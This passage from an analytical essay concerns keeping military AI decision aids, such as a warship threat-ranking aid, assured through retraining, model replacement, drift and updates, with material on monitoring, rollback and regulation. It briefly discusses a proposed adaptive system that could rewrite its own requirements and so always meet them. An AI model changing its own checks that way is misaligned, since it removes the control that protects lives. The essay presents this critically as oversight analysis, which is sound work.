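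In the hypothetical cell, a minimum of five minutes per case would limit 20 reviewers to 2,880 cases a day, and the other 2,120 would wait. That delay may be acceptable for a bridge that will still be there tomorrow, but the minimum is useless for track 31. Even with a bridge, a reviewer who has nothing new to look at may just wait for the five minutes to pass.

To restore 864 seconds for each case, the team would have to accept only 1,000 cases a day or grow to 100 people. A fixed limit on cases per reviewer is easy to audit, but any number chosen in advance is a guess. Commanders could instead tie the limit to the seeded cases, slowing the queue whenever the measured catch rate falls below an agreed level. Shereshevsky and Shany discuss stricter rules that would also reduce the number of cases, such as allowing aid-assisted strikes that would harm civilians only when the target is high-value.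 They concede that defining a high-value target would be difficult.

These measures do not give a reviewer the freedom to refuse, but software can at least require a short reason for approvals as well as rejections and report both to someone outside the targeting chain. If a reviewer approves all 250 cases and misses all five planted errors, the commander would then have to explain what purpose the reviewer's signature serves.

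## Whether assurance survives retraining and model replacement

A commander can plant known errors in the review queue to measure how well reviewers catch the current model's mistakes. If the developer installs a new version, it may make different kinds of mistakes, and the measured catch rate may no longer apply. Most other evidence about a decision aid has the same weakness. Missile trials and experiments with crews describe one version, used under particular conditions by operators with a given amount of practice. Those circumstances change when the enemy buys new weapons, experienced officers leave, or suppliers withdraw their models. Repeating every test after every change would cost too much, so engineers have to work out which parts of the evidence each change has invalidated.

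### What each change undoes

| Change | What the old evidence still shows | What it no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model on a schedule | Which hazards, requirements and test scenarios matter | How the model handles any particular case |
| The model learns in use | How it behaved on the day of delivery | How any one ship's copy behaves now |
| A supplier replaces the model inside the aid | How the surrounding software handles outputs in the old form | Almost everything about the model, including what it refuses to do |
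| The world changes around a frozen model | How the model handles the conditions in the test | How it handles new conditions, or how often the old ones still occur |

Even scheduled retraining can alter any ranking. Suppose the warship's developers add 500 slow attack drones to the training data. If the system used written rules, they could lower one speed threshold and leave the other rules alone. Training adjusts all the model's parameters together, so the new version may flag the drones but also start to rank some helicopters above real missiles.

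Replacing a supplier's language model can break a decision aid even if the new model is just as capable. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. A person could easily delete the marks, but software that passed the answer straight to another program would have failed. Both versions are out of date, but other replacements can cause the same problem. Suppliers often let customers stay on a fixed version for a while and then retire it. A ministry may also have to switch models for political reasons, as the Pentagon did when it fell out with Anthropic.

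Changes in operating conditions are easy to overlook when the model stays the same, because nobody has installed anything new. The test report is still accurate, but it describes conditions the ship no longer encounters. Crew changes matter too, because officers who replace those in the original trial may rely on the same aid quite differently.

### Version records and regression tests

Engineers first need to know what changed. For each version of the threat-ranking aid, they would record the model's parameters, the training data and labels, the code, the thresholds, and the software that displays the reasons. For an aid built on a language model, they would also need to record its standing instructions and the documents it can search. Each ship's log would name the version in use so that an investigator could rerun it.

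The next step is a regression test, which reruns old tests to find out whether a change has broken something that used to work. Suppose the old version handles 9,000 of 10,000 recorded tracks correctly and the new one handles 9,300. The new version might have fixed 600 errors and introduced 300. A programme that compared only the totals would miss the 300 new failures, so testers should read them. If 40 of them involve missiles that the old version handled correctly, the navy should probably refuse the update.

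Recordings make retesting fairly easy. A navy that has saved the raw sensor data from 3,000 missile trials can replay it through each new version overnight. The trials then support a claim about the new version nearly as well as they supported one about the old, because a ranking on a screen doesn't alter the path of a missile. Replay works much less well for a planning aid, because the opponent in a recorded exercise was responding to the old plan, and nobody knows how he would have responded to the new one.

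Recordings also become less reliable as tests when developers repeatedly use them to choose between versions. Suppose developers train 20 candidate versions, each with a true miss rate of 10 missiles in 1,000, and choose the one that does best on a fixed set of 1,000 recordings. If the versions' errors are independent, the winner will typically miss about five, so it looks twice as good as it is. After several rounds, scores on those recordings reveal little about a version's true miss rate. Somebody outside the development team should therefore hold a set of recordings that the developers cannot see, and report only whether a version passed. SERC's workshop report describes internal Pentagon testbeds on which the services could build and run their own benchmarks. These would be a natural place to keep such a set.

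### Detecting drift

Regression tests check a changed model against an unchanged set of cases. Drift detection looks for the opposite problem, in which the model stays the same and its inputs move. One common measure, which lenders have long used to check their credit-scoring models, is the population stability index. An engineer sorts cases into bands and compares each band's share in the test, *e*, with its share now, *a*:

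PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*).

If nothing has changed, the index is zero. For the warship, suppose the share of slow tracks doubles.

| Speed in metres per second | Share in the test | Share today | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| 100 to 250 | 70% | 60% | 0.015 |
| Above 250 | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The index is about 0.085. A common rule of thumb among lenders is that a value below 0.1 needs no action, so a navy that used this rule would ignore the change.

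Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms, because the shares also vary by chance. With three bands and *n* independent tracks, the probability that the index exceeds a threshold *T* when nothing has changed is roughly *e*^(−*nT*/2), where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. A ship that checked 50 tracks a day against a threshold of 0.1 would get a false alarm on 8% of days, or about 30 a year. If two analysts needed a day to investigate each one, false alarms would take up 60 working days a year per ship. With 200 tracks a day, a threshold of 0.059 gives about one false alarm a year and would still catch the doubling of slow tracks on most days. In practice, aircraft often arrive in groups, so the tracks aren't independent and false alarms would be more common than this.

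The index is far less sensitive to a new kind of attack than to a new airline timetable. On the quiet patrol, 20 tracks in 10,000 were hostile. If all 20 switched from flying fast to flying slowly, the index would rise to about 0.00006, a thousandth of the level that sets off the alarm.

Operators' overrides can provide a different signal. In INCOSE's issue, Jimmie McEver of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory gives the example of an aid that decides which vehicles in a fleet need repair first. He would log each time the fleet manager overrules it, because a pattern of overrides may show where the model's assumptions are failing. If officers suddenly start overruling the threat list for slow tracks near one stretch of coast, developers should examine how the model handles those tracks. But overrides, like acceptance rates, are informative only while officers still check the aid's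 output carefully.

An alarm also needs a prepared response. At SERC's workshop, Philip DiBona of Lockheed Martin described tools that monitor both a model's performance and the environment it was designed for, and that can warn the operator, switch to a fallback or disable the model. They record each of these actions and its cause, and commanders can set the thresholds to suit the mission. The workshop report doesn't show how often the tools detect real drift.

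### Silent running, staged release and rollback

A navy can test a new version of a decision aid by running it silently beside the old one, so that the ship records both rankings but the officer sees only the old version's. If the two versions disagree on 500 of 100,000 tracks in a month, analysts need to examine only those 500 to compare them. They might find that the new version was right about 300 and the old one about 120, and be unable to establish what the other 80 tracks were. Silent running can't reveal errors that both versions make, or how officers will respond to the new rankings.

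Staged release covers some of that gap by giving the update to a few crews first. In July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers without staging it, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 80 minutes, but technicians still had to fix many of the crashed machines by hand. The company has since adopted staged releases for such updates.

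The first stage has to include enough ships to find faults. If a fault appears on average once in 100 days at sea, a single ship has a 26% chance of encountering it in a month, while the chance that at least one of five ships does is 78%. Using five ships also exposes five crews to the fault, so they should begin in waters where a bad ranking would do little harm.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, works only if the old version is already on board and can still read the current data, and if the officer knows which version is running. It also brings back the old version's faults. If the navy updated the aid because it missed slow drones, the aid will miss them again after a rollback, and the crew needs to know that before the next watch.

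### When a more accurate aid makes a team worse

Officers learn where an aid is weak. Suppose that on 1,000 tracks, half over open sea and half near the coast, the old aid is right 95% of the time at sea and 70% near the coast. An officer has learned to accept its rankings at sea and to check those near the coast, where she catches 80% of its errors. A new version is right 88% of the time at sea and 90% near the coast.

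| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the aid | 82.5% | 89% |
| Errors at sea, which she accepts | 25 | 60 |
| Errors near the coast | 150 | 50 |
| Coastal errors left after her check | 30 | 10 |
| Total errors that get past her | 55 | 70 |

The new aid makes 65 fewer errors than the old one, but she misses 15 more. Even if she is told about the change and switches her attention to the sea tracks, she misses 12 errors there and all 50 near the coast. That total of 62 is still more than she missed with the old aid, whose errors were mostly in one place, where she could look for them. If she had time to check everything, she would miss only 22.

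In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had online participants decide when to accept an AI's recommendations in a simulated inspection task. Participants learned from experience where the AI failed. An update that made the AI more accurate could still lower the team's performance if it introduced errors in cases people had learned to trust. They proposed measuring an update's compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They also changed the training procedure to penalise new errors more heavily than old ones. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so a developer has to decide how much to give up.

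The experiment used volunteers on an invented task, but its measure takes little extra work to adopt because a regression test already produces the numbers. A navy could require 99.5% compatibility on missiles and accept less on fishing boats. It should also be careful about how it announces an update, because the West Point cadets relied more on an adviser that researchers described as extensively tested, and a crew might extend that trust to a version tested for only a week.

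### From a test at the end to testing throughout

Systems engineers were slow to accept that testing would have to continue after delivery. In INCOSE's June 2026 issue, Cody and Beling describe how their field's idea of what needs testing has grown. In 2020, engineers were still learning that a learned model could perform a function of the system and that it depended on its data in a way ordinary software did not. By 2023 they had moved from asking whether a component was accurate to asking whether people could trust and govern the whole system as it changed. By 2025 they were also considering the organisation around the system.

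Cody and Beling expect a larger change by 2030. They distinguish an AI-enabled system, which uses AI to do its job, from an AI-generated one, in which AI also writes requirements, code, tests or documents. Testers of an AI-generated system would have to examine the process that produced it as well as the system itself. If a language model rewrote the warship's display software every month, for example, the version record would need to identify the model and its instructions, and replacing the model would count as changing the aid.

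They also think that the "model card", a short document describing a model's uses and test results, covers too little for this job. They would replace it with linked records of where the data came from, how the parts connect, which conditions the system performs well in and how closely operators' trust matches its reliability. This would especially help with updates. For example, an engineer who changed the radar feed could find every test result that depended on it without revisiting the rest.

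This is a history of ideas, told by two participants and based largely on reports from SERC's own workshops, and the part about 2030 is a forecast. Megan Clifford's review of those workshops, in the same issue, reports that the programme grew from 17 presentations in 2022 to 60 in 2025. Verification and "lifecycle adaptation" were already on the agenda in 2021, and by 2025 speakers were treating testing as work that runs from development through monitoring to retirement. The growth of a conference doesn't show that defence programmes test this way, or that systems are safer when they do. According to SERC, a panel at the 2025 workshop said that models will need periodic retraining and quality checks, which may require specialised maintenance teams. A navy that spends most of an aid's budget before delivery, as it would for a radar, will not have those teams.

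### Approving a plan for change in medicine

American medical regulators have gone furthest in writing rules for models that change. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This discourages improvements, since each retrained model could mean another application. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA approves the device and the plan together. The FDA issued the current edition of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025, after an earlier edition in December 2024.

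| Part of the plan | What it might contain for software that finds lung nodules on scans |
|---|---|
| The planned changes | Retraining on images from two more makes of scanner |
| The method for developing, testing and installing them | A sealed set of 2,000 scans; at least 95% of nodules found on every make; hospitals told of each update |
| An assessment of their effects | More false alarms on older scanners, and how the manufacturer will limit them |

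The manufacturer can then install any version that follows the plan and passes its tests. A change outside the plan may need a new application, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding. For example, the approved plan for new scanners would not cover the same software if it started recommending surgery.

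The guidance lets a plan include changes that the software makes automatically, so it does not rule out learning in use. But a manufacturer has to state the limits and tests in advance, which is hard for a model that might learn anything. The approach depends on choosing the standard before anyone has a finished update and a deadline. It is probably too new for injury records to show whether devices with such plans are safer.

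### Frozen versions in aviation

Aviation authorities have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its first guidance on machine learning, in 2021, to models that developers freeze before approval. Its 2024 concept paper adds a limit based on how severe a failure could be. Aircraft engineers grade equipment from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where the effects would be minor. EASA will at first accept models that learn from labelled examples only if the application's learned parts are graded below B, and models that find patterns in unlabelled data only if those parts are graded D. It intends to revisit these limits as it gains experience.

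EASA has not yet turned this guidance into binding rules. It proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026 and EASA has yet to respond to them. A second proposal would then apply the general framework to particular kinds of aviation. The November proposal leaves reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

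In June 2026 EASA also published a draft of its next concept paper, which does address reinforcement learning. This does not by itself permit a model to learn in flight, because developers can train it by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before installation. EASA expects monitoring to continue after installation. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators warns that learned systems may be sensitive to model updates and suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect data drift and falling performance.

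In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Learned AI fits the agency's existing practice of approving a particular version of a design, but approving learning AI would require evidence about versions that don't exist yet. The roadmap sets out the agency's plans and doesn't give manufacturers a way to get approval for a model that learns in flight.

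### What defence can take from them

A defence ministry could adopt the medical plan almost unchanged. For the threat-ranking aid, it might let the developer retrain on new tracks from the same radar without fresh approval, if the sealed test shows no rise in missed missiles and the compatibility requirement holds. New sensors, new inputs or letting the aid propose firing would need a full review. Such a plan would suit the Pentagon's demand for rapid updates, because the standards are settled once, in advance. But it also needs a reviewer who is independent of the programme and has time to read it, and the Pentagon's test office has lost about half its staff.

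Aviation's severity-based limits would also transfer well. A navy could allow quick updates to an aid that schedules maintenance but require slow ones for an aid that identifies aircraft.

Feedback is much harder to transfer, because a warship may never find out what a track was. Suppose a navy confirms the identity of 7,000 tracks in 10,000, mostly airliners with published flight plans, and the aid was right about 99% of those 7,000. The other 3,000 include most of the doubtful cases. The aid's accuracy across all 10,000 could be anywhere from 69%, if it was wrong about all 3,000, to 99%, if it was right about them. More airliners won't narrow that range, so the navy would have to spend money finding out what a random sample of the 3,000 were, for example by sending an aircraft to look.

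Secrecy makes this worse because the crew may know that the aid missed a drone, while the developer's engineers lack clearance to see the recording and hear only that performance was poor. Maven's users could walk over to the developers when bad weather hurt an algorithm, but few ships carry a software team. One solution is for cleared staff to retrain and test the model on a classified network and send back only the results. That slows repairs and leaves fewer people able to spot a mistake, and a ship keeping radio silence can't send anything.

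Publishing update plans creates another difficulty, because an enemy who knows a fleet's update schedule can save a new tactic for the week after an update. Medical devices such as nodule detectors don't have this problem, since patients gain nothing by knowing when the next update is due.

### Learning in use against an enemy who adapts

One argument for forbidding systems to learn in use is that each ship's copy soon differs from the one testers examined, so the test evidence may not apply to it. Johnson writes that engineers will need new methods even to define requirements for a system that adapts over time. At SERC's workshop, Laura Otero Hernandez of George Washington University proposed "living" systems that can detect when they no longer meet their mission requirements and adjust those requirements themselves. The idea is at an early stage, and it is flawed for weapons because a system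 that can rewrite its requirements can always meet them. People would have to keep control of at least the requirements that protect lives.

Learning can also go wrong when the enemy isn't trying to deceive the model. One track in ten was hostile in the exercise, compared with one in 500 on patrol. A model that correctly learned the new frequency would divide the odds of an attack by about 55. A track it once scored at 80% would then score about 7%, well under the commander's 20% threshold for firing. The lower score would be right during the patrol until the first day of a war, when it would understate the chance of an attack.

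The case against a static aid is also strong. In 2022, American F-35s flying near Ukraine detected an air-defence radar but didn't identify it, although intelligence officers knew it was there. Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded the wing, later said the radar may have been using a wartime mode that nobody had seen before. The aircraft's signal library was frozen and well tested, but the enemy could still evade it, and an officer who trusts such a library may be in more danger than one who has none.

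However, a frozen model can be replaced quickly. If an enemy introduces a new tactic every 180 days and each repair takes 90, the fleet is exposed half the time. If the repair takes 10 days, it is exposed about 6% of the time. Air forces already update their signal libraries centrally. If a fleet of 20 ships faces 20 missile attacks a year, each ship sees about one attack among hundreds of thousands of harmless tracks, while a central team can study all 20 attacks, test the new version and send it to every ship. For rare threats, quickly replacing frozen models looks better than learning in use, as long as the fleet can receive the updates. A ship cut off by jamming for a month would have to keep using the version it has.

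Onboard learning makes more sense when feedback is fast and frequent. Szajnfarber and her SERC colleagues, in INCOSE's issue, point out that some systems already adapt during a task with older methods such as the Kalman filter. The filter predicts where a track will be at the next radar sweep, compares the prediction with the radar measurement, and corrects its estimate. It gets this feedback every few seconds. Its equations stay fixed while its estimates change, so testers can examine the equations before delivery. Engineers could let a threat-ranking aid adapt in a similar way, for example by adjusting to local radar clutter within set limits while the part that judges hostility stays frozen. They would test the aid at both ends of the permitted range, and the officer would have a button to restore the delivered settings.
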